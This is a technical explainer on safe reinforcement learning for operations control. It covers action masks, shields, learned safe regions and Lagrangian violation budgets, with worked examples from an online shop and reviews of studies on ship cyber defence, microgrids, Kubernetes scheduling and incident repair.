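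The restart's score at noon can still change, because one network calculates the scores for every hour. At midnight, when the mask allows a restart, a successful one earns +1 and adjusts weights that the network also uses at noon, and nothing in training offsets this change. If somebody later removes the mask, the policy may therefore restart search at noon with the full 0.58 probability. Wilson and colleagues treat the mask as part of the deployed system. They say the conditions used in training must also be present when the trained policy runs, and they count this dependency as a drawback.

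Replacing the mask with a penalty can cause the opposite error. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* analyses training in which the policy may try invalid actions. The updates that discourage those actions spread through the shared parts of the network and suppress valid actions in states that training has not visited. The paper is about invalid actions, but penalizing forbidden ones could have the same effect. A shop policy penalized for midday restarts might also become less likely to restart search at 3 a.m.

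Masking only after training enforces the rules, but the policy may plan badly around them. Suppose that 30% of hangs in search clear by themselves within five minutes and the rest never do. Search hangs at 08:55 on a Tuesday. As before, an immediate restart is worth 0.6. A policy trained without a mask values waiting five minutes and then restarting if necessary at 0.3 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.68, so it waits. At 09:00 the mask removes the restart option. If the only useful option left is escalation, which scores 0, waiting was worth only 0.3. A policy trained under the mask has encountered this situation in training, so it restarts at 08:55.

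Using the same mask in training and deployment avoids this mismatch and enforces the rules from the first trial. The mismatch returns whenever the rules change. If the operator extends the protected hours for Christmas, the new mask enforces the change at once, but the policy still plans as if evening restarts were available. If an engineer suspends F₁ until 12:40 as an emergency override, the policy can choose a midday restart based on a score that has never been tested by trying one.

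### Masks in a simulated cyber attack on a ship

Wilson and colleagues trained a policy to defend a ship's control network in a simulator. The network runs the propulsion and chilled water systems. As an attacker infects its nodes, the defender receives alerts and can contain, eradicate or recover one node at a time, or wait. An episode ends when the defender has removed every infection, when the attacker holds every critical node, or after 50 steps. Five masks, written with advice from a cybersecurity expert, apply at every step:

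- If a node has no alert, the defender may not contain it or eradicate anything on it.
- It may not contain a node that is already contained.
- It may not eradicate or recover a node that is not contained.
- It may not start anything on a node where another action is in progress.
- It may not recover a critical node that is online.

The last mask comes closest to an operational rule because it keeps the defender from interfering with an important component that is working. The others mostly remove pointless steps or put the steps in order.

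The study compared three difficulty settings. In the hard one, every healthy node has a 3% chance of a false alert at each step, an infected node fails to raise an alert 25% of the time, and a quarter of the defender's actions fail. Each policy trained for 2.5 million steps. The hand-written defender follows a fixed list of priorities: it contains, eradicates and recovers nodes in turn, starting near the critical ones.

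| Mean reward per episode | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no mask | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| Learned policy with masks | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| Hand-written defender | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |

Masks also sped up learning. In the easy setting, the masked policy reached its best level in under 100,000 steps, compared with about a million without masks. The best result in the hard setting, 0.137, came from combining masks with curriculum learning, which trains a policy on easy versions of a task before harder ones. Curriculum learning without masks scored −0.569.

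The hand-written defender beat the masked policy in the easy and medium settings and lost only in the hard one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that false alerts mislead this defender, which cannot tell them from real ones. An operator whose alerts are reliable might do as well with a fixed procedure.

These scores measure how well the policy learned to defend the ship. The study did not count harmful actions with and without masks, and it left masks based on safety-critical criteria to future work. It also describes the simulator as still too abstract to represent a real system.

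The first mask forbids the defender from containing an infected node until an alert appears, even if all other evidence in the network suggests it is infected. This weakness would matter on a real ship. In the hard setting, alerts from the earliest stages of an attack arrive two steps late, and some never arrive. The masks still improved the average reward, but an operator who writes a similar rule, such as "restart only services that have raised an alarm", relies on the alarms being complete.

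### Masks that carry advice

In the operations research study's air-conditioning experiment, the mask allows a switch-off only if the forecast load for the next 15 minutes reaches a threshold. This rule is advice, not the legal limit of three switch-offs a day. The policy succeeds if the load stays below 1.24 (in the study's units) in every period when the air conditioning is on, and it receives this result only at the end of the day.

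After a million training steps, the policy without a mask solved none of 100 test days. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 also gave 0%. At a threshold of 1.20, the policy solved every day with perfect forecasts, 61% with moderately noisy ones and 34% with the noisiest. The 0% results are probably due to how an untrained policy behaves. If it chooses between on and off at random, it uses all three of its switch-offs within the first hour and a half on average, long before the peak. It then fails every day and never receives a reward to learn from.

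A strict threshold can also forbid a switch-off that the building needs. Suppose the true load is about to reach 1.25, over the limit. The noisiest forecasts, with a standard deviation of 0.40, fall below 1.20 about 45% of the time, and the mask then blocks the right action. The strictest threshold still gave or tied for the best result at every noise level tested, so the benefit to learning outweighed these errors here.

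In the study's inventory problem, a strict mask sometimes raised costs. The policy decides how much stock to order, and two masks keep the order near or above the quantity recommended by a well-known rule. That rule approaches the best possible policy when losing a sale is very expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as holding an item, and delivery times varied, the masks cut the average cost from 8.311 to 7.933 and 8.105. When the two costs were equal, the masks raised it from 3.266 to 3.560 and 3.791, or by 9% and 16%, because the recommended order was no longer the best one and the masks kept the policy from learning a better one.

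For this reason it helps to keep prohibitions and advice in separate masks. F₂ may stop the policy from making the fastest repair to payments, and the operator accepts the slower repair. A rule such as "always try a restart before a rollback" is only a belief about what works. If the belief is wrong, a mask makes the mistake permanent, so the operator should compare results with and without the mask.

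### Masks in Kubernetes scheduling

Hamzeh's scheduler uses three learned policies to choose a machine for each new copy of a program. One favours cheap machines, one tries to keep copies of the same service apart, and one balances the load. Each policy proposes a machine, and the scheduler picks the majority choice, or the cheapest proposal if all three differ. A mask removes any machine without enough free processor capacity or memory for the new copy.

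Hamzeh tested this on an eight-machine Google cluster with three kinds of workload and recorded no rejected placements and no failures that forced a program to restart. The mask may have contributed little to these results, because in this design the learned policies receive only machines that have already met the standard Kubernetes scheduler's basic conditions.

The mask does not prevent the scheduler from placing two copies of a service on the same machine. Both copies will stop if that machine fails, so operators try to spread them. Hamzeh discourages these collisions with a reward of −1 for each one. Depending on the workload, between 4.9% and 7.1% of placements still caused a collision. The default scheduler did worse, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gap. For one workload, its main results list collision rates of 14.8% for the default scheduler and 4.9% for the learned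 one, while a later comparison gives 5.3% and 3.0%.

The policies already receive a flag that shows whether a machine hosts a copy of the same service, so a mask could enforce the limit of one copy per machine without new data. The limit would then hold for every placement, but the scheduler could run out of permitted machines. If a service needs nine copies and there are only eight machines, the ninth copy can't be placed. A mask suits an operator who would rather run eight copies in that case, while keeping the limit in the reward suits one who would accept two copies on the same machine.

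A mask can also be wrong if its data is out of date. The scheduler reads free capacity from a local cache, and a few decisions took around half a second, during which another program could claim the same memory. The shop has a similar problem if it calculates its mask at 08:59:59 and sends the restart at 09:00:01.

### Violations that a one-step mask misses

The masks so far check whether an action breaks a rule when it starts, but some actions break a rule later. Suppose the shop adds migration to its policy's actions, along with a fourth rule that no customer-facing service may be partway through a migration between 09:00 and 18:00 on a weekday. A migration takes 20 minutes and nobody can cancel it. At 08:50 on a Tuesday, the policy proposes to migrate search. A mask that checks the clock allows it because the protected hours have not begun. At 09:00 the migration has ten minutes left and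 breaks the rule. By then the mask cannot prevent the violation, because no available action would stop the migration.

A shield is a filter that also forbids actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Bloem and colleagues in 2012 and to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018). Both used formal methods, which prove guarantees mathematically from a model of the system.

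A shield relies on the safe set, the states from which the policy can still obey every rule indefinitely. A program can find it by working backwards from the violations. In the migration example, with the clock moving in steps of five minutes, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At 09:00, remove every state in which a migration is still running, because those states break the rule.
2. At 08:55, remove the states in which a migration has 10 or 15 minutes left. Whatever the policy does, it will still be running at 09:00.
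3. At 08:50, remove the state in which a migration has 15 minutes left. Five minutes later it will have 10 minutes left, and step 2 has already removed that state.
4. At 08:45, a running migration has at most 15 minutes left, so it will finish by 09:00. There is nothing more to remove.

The shield then allows an action only if it leads to a state that has not been removed. A migration started at 08:50 would have 15 minutes left at 08:55, so the shield blocks it. It also blocks a start at 08:45, which would lead to the state removed in step 3. The last permitted start is 08:40.

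Let S₀ be the set of all states that break no rule. The program calculates S₁, S₂ and so on, where Sₖ₊₁ contains each state in Sₖ that has at least one permitted action whose possible next states all lie in Sₖ. It stops when a pass removes no states. Every state in the final set has a permitted action that keeps the system inside the set, so a system that starts there and follows the shield never runs out of permitted actions, provided the model is right.

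An operator could write this limit by hand as "start time plus 20 minutes must not exceed 09:00". Handwritten limits become harder to get right when rules interact. Suppose every migration must end with a service restart. F₃ allows two disruptive actions an hour, so if the policy has just used both on other services, the migration cannot finish by 09:00 even if it starts at 08:30. The safe set accounts for this automatically as long as the state includes the times of recent disruptive actions.

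The safe set also depends on which actions are available. If the policy could cancel a migration within five minutes, the shield would allow a start at 08:50, because the policy could still start cancelling at 08:55 and satisfy the rule by 09:00. A migration cancelled this way would achieve nothing. The shield only prevents violations, so the policy still has to learn which permitted actions are worth taking.

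### The model behind a shield

To calculate a safe set, the program needs a list of the states that can follow each action. It does not need rewards, and for a hard rule it does not need exact probabilities either. The migration example assumed that every migration takes exactly 20 minutes. If some take 25, the shield has to use 25, and the last permitted start moves to 08:35. If it keeps using 20, it will still permit a start at 08:40, and any migration that starts then and takes longer than 20 minutes will break the rule.

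The number of possible states also makes an exact calculation over the whole shop impractical. If each of the shop's 40 services could be running, restarting or migrating, there would be 3⁴⁰ combinations, or about 12 billion billion, before adding the time of day. The program can instead calculate a separate safe set for each rule, using only the services and variables that affect that rule, or it can look ahead from the current state without calculating the full set.

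Nekoei and colleagues use both shortcuts to control a simulated power supply for a remote village. The village has a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators, and the main rule is that supply must match demand at every moment. The delay comes from the generators, which need a five-minute cool-down after a stop command and a three-minute warm-up after a start command. A badly timed command can make a generator unavailable for up to eight minutes, so stopping one may be harmless at first but cause a blackout six minutes later.

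Before any command to a generator takes effect, the shield simulates the next nine minutes twice, assuming that after this command the controller will only try to start generators. In the first simulation, demand rises and wind falls as fast as the historical records show, the battery discharges at full power, and the emergency reserves are available. In the second, demand and wind stay constant, but the reserves cannot be used. If either simulation shows a shortage, the shield substitutes the closest command that avoids one.

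This look-ahead is simpler than working backwards and somewhat stricter. It checks whether one particular fallback plan would work, so it blocks actions that only a better plan could keep safe. Separate shields enforce the other limits, such as the battery's charge range and each generator's minimum running time of 30 minutes, and a higher-level shield simulates the lower ones. A complete check took under 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor.

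In tests covering 100 simulated days, the shielded policies broke none of the rules. They used 24% less fuel than a fixed procedure used in industry, with similar battery wear. Policies trained and run without the look-ahead shield, but with a penalty for shortages, used more fuel and still sometimes caused shortages. A policy that chose at random behind the shield performed poorly.

The study also compared ways of training with a shield. The best policy was trained with the shield active and no penalty when it intervened. Adding a penalty made the policy too cautious, and it kept generators running longer than necessary to avoid triggering the shield.

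Whether the shield prevents all violations depends on its model, which closely matched the simulated village in this study. The simulation used real demand and wind data, but on a real site demand could rise faster than ever before, or a generator could fail to start. Nekoei and colleagues suggest adding conservative margins where the model is imperfect. For the shop, building the model would probably be the hardest part. How long a migration takes depends on how much data it moves and how busy the network is, and few operators have measured the worst case.

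### Learning the safe region by experiment

When nobody can write such a model, it may be possible to learn the limits from measurements. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) does this for a mobile network whose base stations run partly as software on shared servers. The safe region is the set of configurations, such as processor allocations, that meet the operator's performance limits with at least a chosen probability. Another policy could then use the learned region as a mask.

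The method first observes the network without changing anything. It also needs a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which others, which for this network has 220 variables and 367 links. From the graph and the observations, the method estimates how some changes would affect performance and marks out an initial safe region. It then tries new settings inside that region, favouring those with the most uncertain outcomes relative to their cost. After each trial it updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of meeting the limits and how uncertain that prediction is. A setting joins the region only if its predicted chance, minus a margin for uncertainty, stays above the required level.

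In a small simulated example, the method needed about six unsafe trials before its estimate settled, while two standard methods of constrained reinforcement learning needed more than 60,000. The comparison is loose, because those methods search for one good policy rather than mapping the whole safe region.

Hammar and colleagues then ran the method on a 5G test network built on two servers. In one task, it learned when a busy base station should hand a phone over to the neighbouring station while keeping variation in packet delay under 3.75 milliseconds. Learning was about ten times more efficient when the method started from the causal estimate. In a second task, allocating processor cores, the causal estimate made little difference. The week of monitoring data covered only allocations between 0.6 and 1.0 cores, while the permitted range was 0.3 to 3, so the method had to explore most of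 the range by trial and made several unsafe changes.

The guarantee is much weaker than a hard rule. On the test network, a setting counted as safe if it met the limits with a probability of at least 0.8, so it could miss them up to 20% of the time. The method also aimed for only 70% confidence that its estimated region lay entirely within the true one, and the proof assumes that conditions don't change over time. In a simulation where the load kept rising, the number of unsafe trials increased from about 6 to 20.

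This approach could help the shop find the least memory that its search can use without slowing down. If a trial goes slightly too far, a few pages load slowly, and an engineer can reverse the change within minutes. The business-hours rule requires no such trials, because the operator chose the hours and the system can check them against a clock.

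## Training a policy to stay within a violation budget

A mask can stop the shop's policy from restarting search at noon, but it can't limit how many orders the shop loses to failed repairs in a month. A violation budget sets that limit, and the policy is trained to earn the most reward it can without exceeding it.

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract it from the reward. *AutoGuard*, the proposed security layer for software delivery, uses the reward aΔU + bS − wC, where ΔU is the change in uptime, S is 1 if the action stops the threat and 0 otherwise, and C is the action's estimated disruption to operations. The weights a, b and w determine how much each term counts.

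Suppose b is 1, w is 0.5, and an action leaves uptime unchanged. Stopping a threat is then worthwhile whenever the disruption is below 2. The formula doesn't limit total disruption over a day or a week, so if the number of attacks doubles, the policy will cause about twice as much disruption. The paper gives no values for the weights. It tested the policy in a simulated pipeline and measured detection accuracy, false alarms and recovery time. It didn't measure disruption, so the tests can't show whether the penalty kept disruption low.

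Under a fixed penalty, the number of violations depends on how often the gain from breaking the rule exceeds the penalty. If the shop sets a penalty of 0.5 for a midday restart, the policy restarts search whenever the expected gain over the next best action, before the penalty, is more than 0.5. That might be true of 5% of midday incidents in a quiet month and 30% in the month after a bad release, even though the penalty is the same.

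In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their tests, a simple classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. When they adjusted the penalty automatically during training, the average came within one percentage point of the target for 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried.

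Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties on grounds of accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas an engineer who raises a stated limit from 1% to 3% has to do so openly. They still recommend penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold, such as keeping the number of replicas reasonably steady.

### From a price to a limit

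A CMDP, the constrained decision problem described earlier, includes the violation budget as an explicit constraint. Let R(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π, and V(π) its expected discounted cost, where the cost of an action is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise R(π) subject to V(π) ≤ κ, where κ is the budget.

The usual method combines the two quantities in a formula called the Lagrangian:

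L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(V(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the penalty per violation, and nobody has to choose it by hand. We can instead picture an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, V(π) − κ is positive, and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to R(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest R(π) within the budget.

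Training alternates between the policy and the price. While λ is fixed, the term λκ is a constant, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. The algorithm then measures the cost of the latest batch of decisions, V̂, and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V̂ − κ))

The step size η controls how fast the price moves. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it, but never below zero.

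In the opponent argument, the policy is chosen before the penalty weight. Reversing that order gives the same optimal value in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), provided that the policy may choose actions at random and some policy stays strictly below the violation budget. Randomising matters because it lets a policy achieve any weighted average of two other policies' expected rewards and violations. A neural network trained in small steps may still fail to find the solution.

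### A budget of one violation in ten incidents

Suppose search hangs at noon. Restarting it now is worth 1 but violates F₁ once, while waiting is worth 0.4 and violates no rule. The budget is 0.1 violations per incident.

If the policy restarts search with probability p, its expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.4, or 0.4 + 0.6p, and its expected cost is p. The reward rises with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget by restarting search in 10% of incidents, which gives an expected reward of 0.46.

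The Lagrangian for this case is 0.4 + 0.6p − λ(p − 0.1). The best p depends on whether a restart is still worth more than waiting after λ is subtracted from its reward.

| Multiplier λ | Restart after paying λ | Wait | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Always restart |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Any mixture |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Never restart |

Only λ = 0.6 is compatible with restarting 10% of the time, so that is the multiplier at the solution. It is also the shadow price of the budget, the expected reward gained per unit increase in the budget. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 would add 0.006 to the expected reward.

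No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. Any penalty below 0.6 leads to a restart in every incident, and any penalty above 0.6 leads to no restarts. At exactly 0.6, restarting in 10% of incidents scores the same as restarting in any other share of them.

The policy meets its budget even though it restarts search at noon in one incident out of ten. The budget also doesn't cap the number of violations in a particular month. If a month has 20 such incidents, the policy breaks the rule twice on average, but in about 4% of such months it breaks it five or more times.

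An operator who wants no violations at all could set the budget to zero, because an average of zero allows none. But training has trouble reaching zero, because a softmax policy gives every available action some probability, however small. The multiplier can also never fall, since V̂ − 0 is never negative, so the penalty for a violation keeps rising as long as training produces any. A mask enforces the same rule with a single check of the clock.

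*Learning When to Act* (2026) compared penalizing unsafe actions with overriding them on standard control tasks. An agent trained with a penalty multiplier and a violation budget of 0.01 far exceeded that budget. Its best version violated the safety limit 7.95% of the time on a pendulum task and 35.4% of the time on a task with a small four-rotor aircraft. The final versions were worse, at about 43% and 59%. When the same safety check overrode the action instead of adding a penalty, the violation rate was zero by construction.

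### Keeping the multiplier steady

The multiplier update can also fail to settle. In the noon example, let λ start at 0 with η = 0.1, and let the policy switch to the better option after every update, choosing to wait if the two options are equally good. At first the policy restarts search in every incident, so the measured cost is 1 and λ rises by 0.09 each round. After seven rounds λ is 0.63 and the policy stops restarting. λ then falls by 0.01 a round until it reaches 0.59, when the policy restarts search in every incident for one round and λ jumps to 0.68.

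From then on, the policy restarts every time in one round out of ten and never in the other nine. The restart rate averages exactly 10% over training, but the operator has to deploy a single version, which will either always restart or never do so. Neural networks change more gradually, so the swings are usually milder.

One remedy is to set the multiplier with a PID controller, which responds to how far the cost exceeds the budget (the proportional part), the accumulated excess (the integral part) and how fast the cost is rising (the derivative part). The update above uses only the integral part. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances to the controller and reports less oscillation, so far only in simulation.

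*Job Scheduling in Datacenters using Constraint Controlled RL* (Venkataswamy, 2022) applied the PID version to a simulated data centre with ten resources. The data centre ran on solar and wind power, so the number of usable machines kept changing. The scheduler earned reward for the value of the jobs it ran, and each delayed job added a cost of 1 per time step. Venkataswamy set the limit below the delay cost measured for a scheduler with no constraint. An operator without a contractual target could choose a starting limit the same way.

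The learned scheduler earned 20–28% more job value than four simple scheduling rules under light load, and 1–6% more when the system was full or overloaded. In a test with job records from a real supercomputer, it kept the delay cost low under heavy load, but so did the simple rule of running the shortest job first. The study did not include a learned scheduler without the constraint, so it can't show how much the budget contributed. The results also depended on settings that Venkataswamy tuned by hand. Under the heaviest loads, an integral weight of 1 kept delay costs significantly lower than a weight of 0.01.

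### Constrained policy optimisation

A multiplier reacts only after the policy has overspent. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a method that checks the budget before each update. Starting from the current policy πₖ, the algorithm looks for the new policy π with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

- V(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ κ
- D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The first condition predicts the new policy's cost from data the current policy has produced. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is how much more future cost action a brings in state s than the current policy's actions do on average. The expectation E is over states from the current policy's data and actions from the new policy.

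That prediction is accurate only if the two policies are similar, so the second condition limits how far apart they can be. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over states. The policies within distance δ of the current one form the trust region, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a ball in the space of policies.

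Suppose the policy in the noon example currently restarts in 30% of incidents, and δ is 0.01. No policy inside the trust region meets the budget of 10%, so the algorithm ignores reward for now and only reduces the restart rate. The rate falls to about 24%, then 18%, then 13%, and the policy stays over budget until the fourth update brings it to 10%.

The original paper proves a limit on how far an update can exceed the budget in the worst case. The limit loosens as the trust region grows, and the practical algorithm only approximates the theoretical update. The method is therefore a more cautious way to train a policy to stay within a budget, but the budget is still an average.

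The method also needs fresh experience from each new policy, so the shop's operator would have to train the policy in a simulator or adapt the method to work from logs.

### Budgets and filters in building control

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared a fixed penalty, an adaptive multiplier and a filter in simulated buildings. One policy controlled heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and had to keep every zone within a comfortable temperature range while using little energy and producing little carbon. The filter, called a projection, replaced each action with the nearest one that a model of the building predicted would keep the zones comfortable.

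All three policies used the same network and learning algorithm. The table gives their losses per time step, in thousandths, on four test scenarios not used in training. Total loss combines comfort, energy and carbon.

| | Comfort loss after 50,000 steps | Comfort loss after 3 million steps | Total loss after 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 21.2 | 47.1 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 21.3 | 1.6 | 28.0 |
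| Projection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 57.2 |

The projection kept the buildings comfortable from the start. The multiplier learned the comfort requirement only after a long period of discomfort, but it ended with the lowest total loss. After about 1.3 million steps the projected policy began to waste more energy, and Chen and colleagues could not establish why. Training may have credited the policy for the action it proposed when the building had received a different one. Each method had only two long runs, so the final ranking is uncertain.

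The fixed penalty failed even though its weight was high enough in principle. Chen and colleagues estimated the shadow price of comfort using a separate controller that plans from the building model instead of learning a policy. The penalty weight was about 3.9 times that shadow price, so the best policy under the penalty should also have been the best under a strict limit, but the learner did not find it. Chen and colleagues suspect the training signal was too weak, because all the zones in a building shared one reward.

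Tests of the planning controller also showed that a penalty tuned on some buildings can fail on others. The weight that did best on the training buildings scored 3.9% worse than a strict limit when tested on 48 new ones, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A smaller weight that had been 7.5% worse on the training buildings was 379% worse on the new ones. How hard it is to keep people comfortable varies with the building and the climate, so the best penalty weight does too.

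A policy trained with a multiplier probably has the same weakness once training ends. The multiplier stops changing, and the policy keeps making the trade-offs it learned under the final value. If the shop's incidents change after a redesign and violations increase, the multiplier won't rise unless the operator measures the violations and resumes training.

A budget also has to be achievable. In the building experiment, the multiplier was still rising at the end of training because the policy met its comfort target only when a building was almost empty. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means no solution satisfies the limit. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026), on deciding where to process data from connected devices, avoids this problem by first calculating the best possible schedule and then using its rate of missed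 deadlines as the target, so at least one policy can meet it.

### A repair policy trained on logged incidents

Dai and colleagues combined a violation budget with a filter on individual actions in the same 41-service test application as the payment incident. They injected 11 kinds of fault, including processor overload, lost network packets and wrong clocks. The 1,664 fault events produced 8,320 decision records, and the team used 70% of these for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test. An action counted as a success if the system's measurements recovered within 60 seconds.

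The budget applied to false remediation, meaning a repair that fails or makes the incident worse. Training used a multiplier with a limit of 0.10. Because the policy learned only from logged records, training lowered the estimated value of actions that were rare in those records. For each decision, the policy combined this estimate with the outcomes of the eight most similar past incidents.

After training, each decision goes through four steps:

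1. The system calculates three risk scores for every candidate repair.
2. A filter rejects any repair with a score above its threshold.
3. The policy picks the most promising repair that remains.
4. A learned gate compares the value of that repair with the value of asking an engineer.

The three scores are the blast radius described earlier, the chance that the repair can't be undone, and uncertainty. A model trained on past rollbacks estimates whether the system could reverse the repair in time. Five other models, each trained on a different sample of the records, predict the outcome, and the uncertainty score measures how much their predictions differ. The predictions usually differ more for an unfamiliar fault, which makes a rejection more likely.

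In the payment incident, the policy drained the service's connections after the filter rejected the restart. Draining scored well below the restart on blast radius and difficulty of reversal. The incident ended in 52 seconds.

| | Success | False remediation | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0% |
| Full system | 0.786 | 0.112 | 36.5% |
| Without the risk filter | 0.731 | 0.201 | 3.8% |
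| One combined risk score | 0.769 | 0.152 | 15.2% |
| Fixed escalation threshold | 0.779 | 0.124 | 43.8% |

Dai and colleagues describe the fall from 0.183 to 0.112 as a 39% reduction, though 0.112 is still over the budget of 0.10. With a looser budget of 0.20, the policy stayed within the limit, at a measured rate of 0.162.

The system also escalated 36.5% of its decisions to engineers, and an escalated incident counted as a success in the study if an engineer resolved it. If engineers resolved every escalated incident, the policy itself resolved only about 42% of all incidents, or two-thirds of those it didn't escalate. The runbook resolved 76% of incidents and escalated none.

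Escalation may also explain most of the improvement in false remediation. The paper doesn't specify whether the rate is a share of all decisions or only of executed repairs, but the budget covers all decisions and escalations don't count against it, which suggests a share of all decisions. If so, a runbook that escalated a random 36.5% of its decisions would have a rate of 0.183 × 0.635, or about 0.116, almost the same as the full system's 0.112.

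Removing the filter raised false remediation from 0.112 to 0.201, but it also cut escalation to 3.8%, so more repairs were executed. As a share of executed repairs, failures rose only from 17.6% to 20.9%, so the filter helped much less than the change in false remediation suggests.

Dai and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by adjusting the escalation thresholds of five learned systems until each escalated about 34% of its decisions.

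| | Success | False remediation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.784 | 0.114 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, adapted to logs | 0.771 | 0.138 |
| Fixed escalation threshold | 0.768 | 0.141 |
| Multiplier with one overall cost | 0.766 | 0.145 |
| Learned from logs, no safety constraint | 0.762 | 0.148 |

This is good evidence that the full system uses a given amount of human help better than the other learned systems do. The comparison leaves out the runbook, so it doesn't show whether the full system beats it. If the runbook escalated a random 34.5% of decisions, its rate would be about 0.120, assuming the rate covers all decisions. That would be better than every system in the table except the full one.

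The gate's inputs are the engineers' workload, the service's importance to the business and centrality in the network, the severity of the incident, and confidence in the diagnosis. It escalates less as engineers get busier. At a workload of 0.5 on the study's scale, it escalated 27.8% of decisions, compared with 37.1% for a fixed threshold. At 0.8, it escalated only 2.8%, compared with 7.2%. This saves engineers' time, but a major outage can make engineers busy and mistakes unusually harmful at the same time. An operator might want the gate to wait then rather than act alone.

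The gate learned from executed repairs that had failed or succeeded. Those records don't show whether an engineer would have done better, or how much the interruption would have disrupted the engineer's work. The artificial operator that produced the logs was also more likely to escalate when the engineers were busy, the reverse of what the gate learned to do. The right amount of escalation for a real team is therefore still unknown.

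The system tolerated wrong diagnoses fairly well. When the researchers replaced the true cause with a random one in 10% of test incidents, its false remediation rate rose from 0.112 to 0.128, while the runbook's rate was 0.206. With 30% replaced, the system's rate reached 0.151. Wrong diagnoses are common in real incidents, so this result may matter more to an operator than the main comparison.

### Limits that suit a budget

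Budgets suit harms that the operator already measures as a rate. Many service-level agreements limit such a rate, for example by promising that 99.9% of requests will succeed. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) applies this approach to controlling a mobile network. The policy minimises energy use while keeping the average service-level violation rate, delay and data throughput within limits. Without these limits, the policy could save power by making the service slow.

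An average can hide harm concentrated in one group. If payments account for 5% of the shop's requests, a fifth of payment requests could fail while the overall failure rate stayed at 1%. Separate budgets prevent this. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* gives each class of task except the least critical its own limit on missed deadlines and its own multiplier. If one class misses too many deadlines, only that class's multiplier increases.

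A budget also suits cumulative disruption. The shop might tolerate 200 lost orders a month from repairs that go wrong. A policy trained with that budget learns which repairs are worth the risk, but losses can still exceed 200 in an unlucky month. The operator can add a count of lost orders to the policy's state and a mask that forbids further disruptive actions once the count reaches, say, 180. The margin is necessary because the shop can count the orders lost to a repair only after the repair has run.

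Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows when the operator should allow some harm. They rescored their planning controllers with a much lower value on comfort. Once that value fell below the shadow price, controllers that sometimes let a room get too warm or cold outperformed the strict one by up to 28%. For the shop, a brief slowdown in search may cost less than the extra servers needed to prevent it.

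### How much the logs can show

Training a policy from logs requires estimating the results of its choices from the results of someone else's. The standard correction, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged decisions that the new policy would make more often. Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 midday hangs, and its engineers restarted search in 20 of them. If a new policy would restart search in half of all hangs, each of those 20 restarts has to count 25 times. One additional failure among them would raise the estimated failure rate by 2.5 percentage points. If the engineers never restarted search at midday, the logs contain no restarts to weight, so this method cannot estimate how often they would fail.

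According to Dai and colleagues, the rate of false remediation stays below 0.10 + ξ + ζ if the logs cover the situations that the deployed policy will encounter and the learned values are accurate to within ξ. The term ζ is the error from estimating costs with limited data. The measured rate of 0.112 would fit this bound if ξ and ζ added up to at least 0.012. They say that nobody can verify in practice whether the logs cover those situations, and they don't call the result a formal guarantee.

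A smaller violation budget requires more past records to support it. *Joint SLA Admission and Risk Allocation for Cloud Resource Provisioning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that reserves processor capacity and memory, with a shared limit on shortages of either. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 past records to support a shortage allowance of α. An allowance of 5% needs 19 hourly records, and splitting it equally between processor and memory raises the minimum to 39. The controller requires more records when neighbouring hours resemble each other, because similar hours add little information.

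In 100 simulated runs with 96 hours of history, the controller never had enough evidence to choose its own split and always used a simpler fallback. With 192 hours, it chose a split in 86 runs. Averaged over all 100 runs, shortages fell from 5.80% to 4.77% of hours, while the combined cost of shortages and idle capacity rose by about 4%. Results on data from a real hosting company were inconclusive about whether shortages rose or fell. Xu and colleagues warn that passing the checks does not ensure that the controller will meet its target on future workloads.

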